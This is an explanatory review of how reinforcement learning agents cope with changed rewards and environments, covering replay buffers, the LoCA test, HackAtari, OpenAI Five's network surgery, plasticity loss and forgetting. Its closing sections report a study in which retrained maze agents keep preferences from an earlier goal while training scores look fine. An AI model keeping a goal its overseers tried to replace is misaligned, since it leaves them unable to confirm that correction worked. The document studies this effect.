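The first trip doesn't change the junction's value, because the robot leaves the junction before it encounters the new reward. The correction moves back one state per trip, so with four more states in the hall, the junction's value would not begin to fall until the sixth trip.

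Some algorithms speed this up with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent steps that lets the agent use one unexpected result to correct the values of all those steps. An example is Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest value available. A trace helps only along the route the agent has just taken, so places it hasn't visited since the change keep their old values.

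The robot encounters a reward cut at depot A because it goes there. If the reward at depot C changed to 50 instead, the robot would have to turn right twice by chance to discover the change. A robot that has stopped exploring would never do this, and one that acts at random on 10% of its steps, with half of those random turns to the right, would do it on about one trip in 400.

### Replaying old steps

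A replay buffer can spread the correction without extra trips. It stores a step in which the robot turned left at s0, earned 0 and reached s1. This record is still accurate, because only the reward at the depot has changed. Each time the program replays it, the value of a left turn falls just as it would after a real trip, so once Q(s1, forward) is 2, two replays are enough to make the robot turn right. This works because the buffer records that a left turn leads to s1, which the table of Q-values does not.

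But the buffer also contains old deliveries to depot A, each with a reward of 10, and replaying them raises Q(s1, forward) again. If a fraction f of the stored deliveries to A are old, the value settles around 10f + 2(1 − f). The robot will turn right only when 0.9 times this value is below 4.5, so f must be below 0.375. If the buffer holds 1,000 old deliveries and the program deletes none of them, the robot must make 1,667 new deliveries to A before its preference changes. Someone who knows exactly which rewards have changed could avoid this by rewriting them in the buffer.

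Dyna, an early model-based method, learns a model as it acts and trains its values on both real and simulated steps. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a review of agents that keep learning, that Dyna adapted to changes in small navigation tasks. The standard test of whether larger model-based agents can do the same comes from research on animals and people.

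### Revaluation experiments

In a typical revaluation experiment, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach. They then return the lever and check whether the rat presses it less. A rat that has learned only that pressing is good will keep pressing until it experiences the bad outcome, while a rat that knows pressing leads to this food can stop immediately.

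Edward Tolman reviewed experiments in which rats explored a maze without food. Meinert and colleagues describe that the rats improved abruptly once food appeared, and soon did nearly as well as rats that had received food from the start. They had learned the layout, but nobody could have seen this in their behaviour until there was a reward to reach.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced a related task for people in 2011. A person's first choice usually leads to one of two situations but occasionally to the other, where a second choice may win money. The slippery junction described earlier is similar. Suppose the robot turns left, slides into s2 and finds that depot B now pays unusually well. A purely model-free learner credits the left turn and becomes more likely to repeat it. A learner with a map turns right next time, because that is the reliable way into s2. People in the experiment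 showed a mixture of the two patterns.

### The LoCA test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into a test for reinforcement learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation or LoCA. The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The robot's building already has this shape, with depot A as T1, hall s1 as the zone and depot B as T2.

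| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In phase 2 the agent can learn that T1 now gives less reward, but it cannot revisit the rest of the environment. To then head for T2 from places it hasn't seen since the change, it has to combine the new reward with what it learned in phase 1 about where its actions lead.

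In the original version, the researchers measured how much more training each method needed in phase 3. They paused regularly to run the agent from the middle of the environment and counted how often it failed to reach T2. If it failed in 40% of runs and the next check was 1,000 steps later, they added 400 steps to its *regret*. They also measured the regret of agents that learned the second task from scratch, without the first two phases. These are some of the results from a small grid world:

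| Method | Regret from scratch | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Planner that recalculates all values | 7,290 | 0 |
| Same planner, with irrelevant information added to each state | 32,980 | 0 |
| Planner that recalculates only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |

The planner with irrelevant information learned the task from scratch about as slowly as Sarsa(λ), but it adapted to the new reward immediately. Learning speed on a single task is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can adapt to a change.

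van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and had done very well on Atari games. They used a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. MuZero failed to adapt effectively.

### Why agents with a model can fail

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test so that an agent passes if, by the end of phase 2, its average return from starting points across the environment is close to the best possible. They compared three planners that differ only slightly, each of which stores its model in a table.

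| What the model predicts | Whose value each planning step updates | Adapted in phase 2? |
|---|---|---|
| The next state | A random state | Yes |
| The next state | The current state | No |
| The state two moves ahead | A random state | No |

All three learned the first task about equally fast. Sarsa(λ) also failed to adapt, but it scored higher in phase 2 than the two planners that failed. It kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, while those planners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

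A planner that updates only the current state's value never recalculates the values of distant places in phase 2, because it is always near T1. The robot's building is too small to show this problem, since looking one step ahead from the junction already gives the correct value of 1.8. But if the robot started in a lobby and had to choose between this junction and another one, it would still count this junction as worth 9 and might therefore choose it. Wan and colleagues believe a similar problem partly explains MuZero's failure, because MuZero updates values only for states on the paths it has taken.

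The two-step model predicts where the agent will be after two moves but takes only the first move as input, so its prediction depends on how the agent usually chose the second move during training. For the robot, it would predict that a right turn leads to depot B. If depot C's reward rose to 20, a planner using this model would miss the route to C even after learning the new reward. Belief maps share this limitation because they count the visits expected under one policy. Successor features, covered in a later section, share it too.

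Neural network models introduce another difficulty. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn their models from images. PlaNet uses its model to compare possible actions before each move, while DreamerV2 uses its model to generate practice experience for an actor and a critic. The task was to move the tip of a two-part arm to one of two targets. Both agents did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2.

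Both train their models on a large replay buffer, which in phase 2 still contained many steps with the old reward of 4 at T1. In a later repeat of the experiment, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 there instead of the correct 1. Since the reward at T2 was 2, many paths would have led to the wrong target even with perfect planning. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of phase 2, the model learned the correct reward for T1. But with no examples from elsewhere, it forgot the rewards for the rest of the environment, including T2. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it has learned about one thing while training on another, because each update adjusts weights that also affect its outputs in other situations.

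The researchers avoided both problems with a simpler model. They modified a version of Dyna whose predictions are weighted sums of many features. Only a few features are active in any state, so learning about one place hardly affects others. They also made it plan from states the agent had visited. This version reached nearly the best possible return in phase 2 on Mountain Car, even when the car's movements were partly random. When they replaced the weighted sums with neural networks, the method no longer adapted well with any of the buffer sizes they tried.

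### Repairs

An obvious remedy is to delete only the outdated stored steps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues do this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), without telling the agent that anything has changed. They first train a network to estimate how close two states are, based on whether the agent can get from one to the other in a single action. When a new step arrives and the buffer already has enough steps from nearby states, the program deletes the oldest of those.

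In the delivery robot's buffer, each new delivery worth 2 would replace an old one worth 10. The record that a left turn leads to s1 would stay, because the robot has not returned to the junction. If the buffer kept at most 50 steps from each neighbourhood, 50 new deliveries would replace all the old rewards. In the earlier example, it took 1,667 deliveries to outweigh them.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all came close to the best possible return in phase 2. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 steps, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In a small grid world, very large ordinary buffers worked for a while, when they held enough new steps to correct the reward at T1 and still had old steps from everywhere else. Performance got worse again as the program deleted the old steps.

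The tasks were fairly easy because the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, the agent could explore everywhere by acting at random, and only the reward changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that if the transitions changed too, the distances between states could change, and the program would have to keep relearning which states are close together.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the model into parts. Their program groups states by reward and gives each group its own stored steps and part of the network for predicting reward. When a reward doesn't match anything seen before, the program works out which group it belongs to, deletes that group's old steps and retrains only that part of the network. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the agent cannot forget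 what it learned there.

These agents adapted much faster than those with local forgetting. They also worked in two harder versions of the test, one with random variation in the rewards and one in which the zone around T1 became slippery as well. A version with fully separate models took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent, but sharing most of the network removed nearly all of the extra memory and time. But the test suits this method unusually well because its rewards fall into three clear groups (T1, T2 and everywhere else), which the program found in every run. Grouping states by reward would be harder in a task where rewards vary gradually from place to place.

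Both repairs apply to agents that have a model and are still learning when the reward changes, so someone who has only a finished policy network can't use either.

### Newer model-based agents

Most tests of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, have involved broader changes than the one in LoCA. *Mars* (2024) took an agent trained in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, and placed it in worlds with altered rules. Its average reward fell from 11.5 to 5.3 when the terrain changed, to 3.0 when the dependencies between tasks changed, and to 1.2 when terrain, survival rules and task dependencies changed together.

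Such agents can recover with more experience. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent based on DreamerV3 learned to drive a scale-model car in simulation and then continued training on the real car. It took around 40,000 steps to adjust to the real car and about 10,000 for a single later change in how the car handled. The reward stayed the same in these experiments, but *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed it by varying the speed at which simulated robots had to run. A standard Dreamer agent struggled, while versions that also received or inferred a description of the current task adapted.

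Forgetting is also still a problem. Meinert and colleagues cite a study in which DreamerV3 learned several Atari games in sequence and lost much of its ability at the earlier ones. A buffer that kept a more representative sample of old experience reduced the loss. In their view, none of the methods they reviewed has been shown to let an agent keep correcting the parts of its model that have become wrong while preserving the parts that are still right.

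### Changes to the environment

In the earlier example, if builders reroute hall s1 to depot C, the robot must make several wasted trips before it turns right, just as it must when depot A's reward falls.

A robot that relies on a camera can also fail when only the appearance of its environment changes. If someone repaints the hall, every action still leads to the same place and earns the same reward, so the best policy is unchanged. But the network receives images unlike any in its training and may choose different actions, so checking that the best policy is unchanged isn't enough to show that the robot will still follow it.

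Researchers often test this on Atari games because they can compare many trained agents on them. The games' source code isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters them by overwriting values in memory while they run. For example, to make the opponent in Pong stand still after returning the ball, it keeps replacing the opponent's position with the previous one. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. The researchers trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on the variations, then trained other agents directly on the variations. A few people played both the originals and the variations.

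| Game and change | PPO agent, original | Same agent, changed game | PPO agent trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
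| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The agents trained on the changed games show how much of each drop in score was avoidable. Boxing with one arm is somewhat harder, but an agent trained for it scores 82.2, so the extra difficulty explains only a small part of the fall from 90.9 to 1.9. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. Changing the colour of the cars doesn't affect the best way to cross, but it still lowered the agent's score by about a fifth.

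In the game Kangaroo, the player has to climb to a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen and can also score by punching monkeys on the way. When the monkeys were removed, people reached the top easily, but even agents trained on the changed game scored nothing because they never came across the reward for finishing the level. A change that makes a game easier for people can therefore make it harder for an agent that learns only from rewards.

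The 2025 HackAtari experiments mentioned earlier, by Blüml and colleagues, included a larger study with about 130 people. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pacman. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a more elaborate network, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other image-based agents did worse.

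These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The variation always came last, so some of the human improvement may be due to practice. The researchers also chose variations that most agents did badly on and that they expected people to do well on. Across their wider set of variations, IMPALA scored above human experts on average, despite its losses.

Blüml and colleagues also tested *object-centric* agents, which receive a list of the objects on the screen and their properties instead of the raw image. Colour changes hardly affected them. Agents whose policies were decision trees lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-centric agents lost a lot of their score on most variations that changed the gameplay. A list of objects removes irrelevant details from the input, but it doesn't stop an agent from relying on the wrong object, as the Pong agents did with the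 opponent's paddle.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that others can change the rules directly, and tests PPO agents on variations of 15 of them. The agents scored lower on most variations, including those that simplified the game or changed only how objects looked. The researchers warn that some variations change the objective or the best policy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret.

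Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average loss in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, where they tested one HackAtari variation in each of ten games. A PPO agent playing from images lost only 7% of its score. This average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so it could hide complete failures in one or two games. It also comes from a different selection of variations than the 2025 human study, and the choice clearly has a large effect on the result.

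The object-centric agents in these experiments differed mainly in how they received positions. Two kinds of agent that received each object's position on the screen lost 30% and 62%. When the researchers gave positions relative to the player's character instead, the losses fell to 4% and 7%. They also shifted the whole picture slightly, without changing the game:

| Agent's input | Loss on ten game variations | Loss when the picture shifts |
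|---|---|---|
| Image | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions, transformer network | 30% | 50% |
| Relative positions, transformer network | 4% | About 1% |
| Screen positions, simpler network | 62% | 44% |
| Relative positions, simpler network | 7% | 5% |

Relative positions help because a shift moves the player and every other object by the same amount. The differences between their positions don't change, so the agent receives exactly the same input as before. However, designers need software that finds the objects reliably, and they have to choose this input before training, including a suitable reference point. In a simple game of tag, Derstroff and colleagues found that agents given positions relative to themselves caught their target about 22 times in 500 steps. Agents given positions relative to an unimportant moving object caught the target less than once on average.

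## Continuing training or starting again

When a change alters the best policy, someone eventually has to train the agent on the new task, either by continuing from its existing weights or by starting with a new network. Continuing seems likely to take less training, because most of what a delivery robot has learned about driving down halls, for example, still applies after a depot closes. The best-documented comparison of the two approaches used an agent that played a video game.

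### OpenAI Five and a game that kept changing

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained it with PPO from June 2018 to April 2019, and it beat the world champions on April 13, 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the team kept training a single agent while its task changed, for three reasons. First, the team revised the rewards, the observations and the network as it learned what worked. Second, it started with a simplified version of the game and gradually added characters, items and actions. Third, the game's publisher, Valve, kept releasing new versions, which the agent had to play to face human opponents. The team switched to one of these eight days before the match against the champions.

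Even a small change can make old weights unusable. A network's first layer has a set of weights for each input, so if the designers add an input, the saved weights no longer fit. The team used *surgery*, editing the saved network to fit the new format and play as well as before, and then resumed training. They performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed.

If only the size of the network changes, the edited policy can give exactly the same action probabilities as the old one for every observation. Suppose the delivery robot's owner adds a battery sensor, and one unit in the first layer computes

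0.8 × (distance to the sign) − 0.3 × (speed)

Surgery adds a third term, 0 × (battery level). The unit's output is the same at any battery level, so the robot drives as it did before. If the battery level is useful, further training will move the new weight away from zero.

To add a unit in the middle of the network, the team gave it random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it had no effect on later layers at first. The incoming weights have to be random because new units with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. This method didn't work when the team doubled the network's memory from 2,048 units to 4,096, because each memory unit feeds back into the others. The team instead gave the new memory units small random weights, as large as they could be without noticeably weakening the agent's play.

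Changes to the game itself needed a different approach. For example, a script had controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead character back immediately, and the team wanted the agent to take over. When the agent took control of buyback in every game at once, it used it badly. During training, it then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. The team introduced such changes in a few training games at first and slowly raised the share to 100%. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

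Surgery could add parts to the network but rarely remove them, so obsolete inputs stayed in place with constant values. In one case, this left 128 parameters with no purpose. A team member discovered by accident that setting them to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unedited one. The team didn't know why zero was a special value.

### What surgery saved and what it cost

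After the match, the team trained a new agent, called Rerun, using only the final version of the game, the network and the code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures cover only the processors that updated the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the training cost.

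Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 20 × 2 = 40 months instead of 10. They call this comparison naive because in practice they would have made fewer changes. At Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days each, twenty restarts would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used. Continuing used less compute if restarting would have meant more than about five complete training runs. But Rerun benefited from everything the team had learned by then, so earlier restarts would probably have needed more than 150 petaflop/s-days each.

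Surgery also had a less visible drawback. OpenAI Five plateaued at a lower level of skill than Rerun reached, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. Nobody established why OpenAI Five plateaued lower, but leftover parts, months of experiments with the training settings, and a declining ability to learn could all have contributed.

Starting again can lose a helpful training order that nobody planned. Rerun trained with every item from the beginning, and one of them, the Divine Rapier, could send the agents into a feedback loop that made them worse. With the item banned, they kept improving. OpenAI Five had encountered the Rapier only after several months, when its reward already put full weight on the team's success instead of each player's own. Berner and colleagues suspect that this order protected it.

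A team can also combine the two approaches by continuing to train one agent while the design is changing, then training a new one once the design settles. For OpenAI, this brought total training compute to about 920 petaflop/s-days, a fifth more than for OpenAI Five alone, and produced a much stronger agent.

### Reusing the old critic

An archive from an actor-critic algorithm includes a critic, which estimates the value of actions on the assumption that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. Further training is meant to change that policy, so the saved critic may be less useful than it seems.

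Suppose depot A gives a reward of 4, depot B gives 5 and depot C gives nothing. The robot has learned by imitating a driver who always turned left at the junction and, on the rare occasions he was in hall s2, drove to C. Under this policy, a left turn at the junction is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and a right turn is worth 0. Under the best policy, which goes from s2 to B, a right turn is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A perfectly accurate critic of the old policy therefore values the left turn more highly, although the right turn is better under the best policy.

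In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested how much a pretrained critic helps on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a can in a bin. They first trained a policy to imitate between 10 and 100 demonstrations, depending on the task. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using either a critic trained on the same demonstrations or one that started from random weights. The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early, the advantage later disappeared.

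To check whether weak demonstrations were the cause, they repeated the comparison with an initial policy that already succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Its critic's rankings of actions were close to those of critics trained fully by reinforcement learning, but still somewhat different. Three methods of improving the critic before the agent began acting made no difference.

More varied experience did help. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same demonstrations, let each act, and put all the resulting steps in the replay buffer before reinforcement learning began. Performance was on average 1.26 times as high as with the pretrained critic, and five extra policies worked best of the numbers they tried. Collecting the extra steps takes time, and each result comes from only three random seeds.

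Every agent in this comparison started with a pretrained policy, so the experiment gives no reason to discard the actor. The critics had learned from demonstrations, which show few bad actions. A critic saved from a full reinforcement learning run might be more useful, because it has usually encountered many. But the reward stayed the same throughout these experiments. If the owner has changed the reward, the old critic's values are also out of date.

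### Networks that stop learning

An agent trained on one task may learn a new one more slowly than a network with random weights would. One cause is *plasticity loss*, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it can leave old skills intact.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that early training can cause lasting damage. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained it normally. After almost a million new steps, it hadn't recovered.

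In a second experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates per step, which was too many, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and otherwise identical settings. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but lost the ability to learn from it.

This suggests resetting the network but keeping the buffer, as a compromise between continuing and starting again. Nikishin and colleagues did this every 200,000 steps on a set of simulated control tasks. With resets, the typical score of soft actor-critic rose from 501 to 656, and that of DrQ, a version that learns from images, rose from 569 to 762. Agents usually regained their earlier performance within a few thousand steps of a reset. Emptying the buffer as well greatly harmed performance. Nikishin and colleagues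 suggest that the buffer acts as a model of the world, which the agent keeps when the network loses its learned behaviour. An owner who has changed the reward would have to correct the old rewards in the buffer first.

Repeated changes can also degrade a network. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, its performance also collapsed, after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. By then, most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning almost never active. OpenAI Five improved over ten months of PPO training, so such a collapse isn't inevitable.

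Dohare and colleagues also directly compared continued training with starting again, using a network that classifies images. The network began with five types of object and gained five more at each later stage, up to 100. It could still train on all the old images, so forgetting wasn't an issue. At each stage, the researchers also trained a new network on the same images. The old network was better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 types, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. This resembles OpenAI Five's plateau, though the cause may have been different.

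They found two remedies that work while training continues. One penalises large weights. The other, *continual backpropagation*, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step. With both, the ant largely kept its ability to adapt. Some popular techniques, including the standard optimiser Adam, made plasticity loss worse in their image experiments.

Researchers still disagree about the causes of plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory with two causal mechanisms. One is a weakening of the gradients that drive learning, for which the paper offers a remedy. But in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues write that the mechanisms have not been clearly identified. They found that the amount of plasticity loss in PPO agents with continuous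 actions depends significantly on how widely the policy varies its actions.

An owner can measure plasticity without knowing what causes its loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, take a network's current outputs, add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each, and train the network to match the shifted outputs for a fixed number of steps. Its plasticity is

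(error before − error after) ÷ error before

The error before training, averaged over the random offsets, is about 0.5. If a new network reduces the error to 0.1, its plasticity is 0.8. If a copy of the robot's old network reduces it only to 0.4, its plasticity is 0.2, and it will probably learn a new task slowly. The test needs some typical observations but no rewards or access to the building.

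Bordne and Biedenkapp used this test on soft actor-critic agents learning three simulated tasks with noisy sensors or motors. Periodic resets improved results on the two harder tasks, especially as the sensors got noisier, but didn't help on the easiest one. Plasticity fell most early in training, so an agent may have lost much of it long before a new owner receives it. In the hardest settings, the main problem was that the Q-values grew out of control. An agent may therefore fail to learn a new task because its training method is unstable, which could ruin a fresh network too.

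### Skills lost during further training

Someone who continues training usually wants the agent to keep most of its skills. Suppose the delivery robot must now start each trip in a lobby outside the junction. It can navigate the halls but can't find its way out of the lobby. While it learns to do so, it never reaches the junction, so by the time it gets out, catastrophic forgetting may have erased what it learned about which way to turn there.

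*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in three environments. In one, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push another object around a wall. The initial policy could already do the last two. With ordinary further training, it learned the whole sequence no faster or better than a new network, because it forgot the last two skills while practising the first two.

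They also tested a policy for NetHack, a complex dungeon game, that had learned by imitating a scripted player. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely got past the first level. Further training therefore took place mostly on that level, and the policy's score fell and never recovered.

In both cases, the remedy was to penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. For the robot arm, the researchers saved situations from the original training, along with the actions the old policy would take in them, and penalised the new policy for acting differently. The arm then completed all four stages 80% of the time. For NetHack, applying the penalty in the agent's current situations worked better, and the score rose to more than 10,000. Doing the same for the robot in the lobby would be a mistake, because it would hold the robot to its old behaviour in the lobby, where that behaviour is useless.

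In *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for Contra, a shooting game still in development, and used surgery to continue training as the game changed. When they added an input that told the agent which goal to pursue, its basic skills got worse. They responded by adding a penalty that applied only when the goal input was empty, and by having 20% of the machines that collect experience continue the original training.

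A penalty like this preserves everything the old policy did, including the behaviour that served its old goal. If depot A has closed, penalising changes at the junction will keep the robot turning left. The owner should apply the penalty only to behaviour that is still right, such as driving smoothly through the halls, and that requires knowing which parts of the behaviour serve the old goal.

### What remains of the old goal

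Even without a penalty, an agent may keep its old goal. Brown and Young studied this with the 108 maze agents described earlier, which they trained using PPO. Each training maze contained one object, and the agent earned 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single object for 3 million steps. The other 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million.

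The researchers then ran each agent 100 times with each of the 276 possible pairs of test objects and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents' preferences were consistent, so it makes sense to ask which training stage each preference came from.

Many of the two-stage agents' preferences came from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on the cross. The two-stage agents showed the same pattern on average. The second stage neither rewarded nor discouraged the earlier preferences, because its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds.

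When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent that trained on one red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent that had trained only on the cross. Heading for anything red already earned the reward, so training did little to teach it about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

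Scores during training can hide this. Agents often did badly for a short time when the goal changed and then recovered, but some showed no drop because the new object had a feature they already pursued. An owner might take the lack of a drop as a sign that retraining is going well, when the agent may just be following part of its old goal.

### A model of how goals change

To predict these effects, Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, as many as there are features (four colours and six shapes), and simulates how training changes them. The numbers are "latent" because the researchers infer them from the training history instead of reading them from the network.

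The first step is to assign each object a value, v, by adding the values of its colour and its shape. The model then converts values into choices. The chance of reaching an object is proportional to eᵛ, and the chance of reaching nothing is proportional to 1. If a maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ ÷ (1 + eᵛ)

Next, the model simulates a training stage by changing the ten numbers in small steps that increase p. A bonus for randomness, of strength τ, keeps v from growing forever, and the changes stop when v reaches 1/τ. Each new stage starts with the numbers from the end of the previous one.

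A table of weights, the *saliency matrix*, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Brown and Young fitted this matrix, τ and the starting value to their agents' recorded choices. These come to 57 numbers, shared by all agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

A simplified version shows how blocking arises. Suppose the delivery robot trains to reach a green square sign, and the owner then replaces the sign with a green round one and continues training. Assume that every feature starts at 0 and has the same learning rate, that features don't affect one another, and that training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.4 (the fitted τ of 0.698 gives 1.43).

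In the first stage, green and square each rise to 0.7. When the second stage begins, the round sign is already worth 0.7 because it is green. It needs only another 0.7, which green and round share equally, so green ends at 1.05 and round at 0.35, while square stays at 0.7.

| Training | Green | Square | Round | Value of green square sign | Value of green round sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square sign only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
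| Square sign, then round sign | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Round sign only, new network | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The retrained robot does as well on its new task as a robot trained from scratch would, since both value the round sign at 1.4. But if someone puts the old sign back up next to the round one, the model predicts that the retrained robot will go to the old sign 53% of the time and the round one 38%. It predicts that a robot trained from scratch will go to the old sign 28% of the time and the round one 57%.

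A possible remedy, also based on the model, is to leave the old sign up during retraining but not reward deliveries to it. The next simulated step would lower the value of square, raise the value of round, and hardly change green. Placing the coins randomly in CoinRun had a similar effect.

### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including 190 whose mazes also contained an unrewarded object. They compared it with simpler versions, using an error measure that is 0 for perfect predictions.

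| Information used | Error |
|---|---|
| None (every outcome equally likely) | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All stages in order | 0.151 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which supports the claim that old goals persist. Ignoring the order of the stages barely changes the predictions. Order clearly matters for some pairs of goals that share a feature, but either it explains little of the overall variation or the model doesn't capture it well.

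The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. This fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out the chance of reaching neither object. Both figures are for the same agents they used to fit the model. In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two. The error rose to 0.185, still well below the 0.264 of the version that used only the last stage.

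All of this evidence comes from one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The goals were objects with two visible features, which suits a model that adds up feature values. A goal such as "deliver parcels without blocking the fire exit" is harder to break into separate features. Brown and Young note that much longer training might weaken old preferences, although in their model the changes stop once the new goal is valuable enough. They were motivated by language models, which go through several stages of training, but they didn't test any.

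The mazes show that a second round of training can succeed completely by its own measure and still leave the first goal in place. They provide less evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. In many real tasks, the old goal is still present during retraining, as depot A would be if its reward had only been reduced, so the agent has a chance to learn that the goal is no longer worth pursuing. The risk is probably greatest for goals that never come up during retraining.

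### Testing before and after

An owner with a simulator can first train a copy of the old agent and a new network on the changed task for the same limited number of steps. Starting again is the better choice if the old agent learns more slowly or does much worse on Bordne and Biedenkapp's plasticity test. A long history of changes also favours starting again, as does a task that has now settled into its final form. Continuing is more attractive if the design will keep changing or every trip takes place in a real building. If a replay buffer survives, the owner should also try a new network with the old buffer, after correcting the rewards. If only a policy network survives, there may be no critic or optimiser state to continue from.

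The average score on a new task doesn't fully show how well a retrained agent has adapted. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) separately measures how many steps an agent needs to recover from a change and how well it performs in the end. In a grid world where lava suddenly became harmful, a PPO agent never got back to the best possible performance, while two model-based agents did. When lava instead became safe and opened up a shortcut, DreamerV2 never found it. Checking only for a drop in score would have missed this problem, because the old route still worked. Comparing the agent with a newly trained one, or with a known best route, would reveal it.

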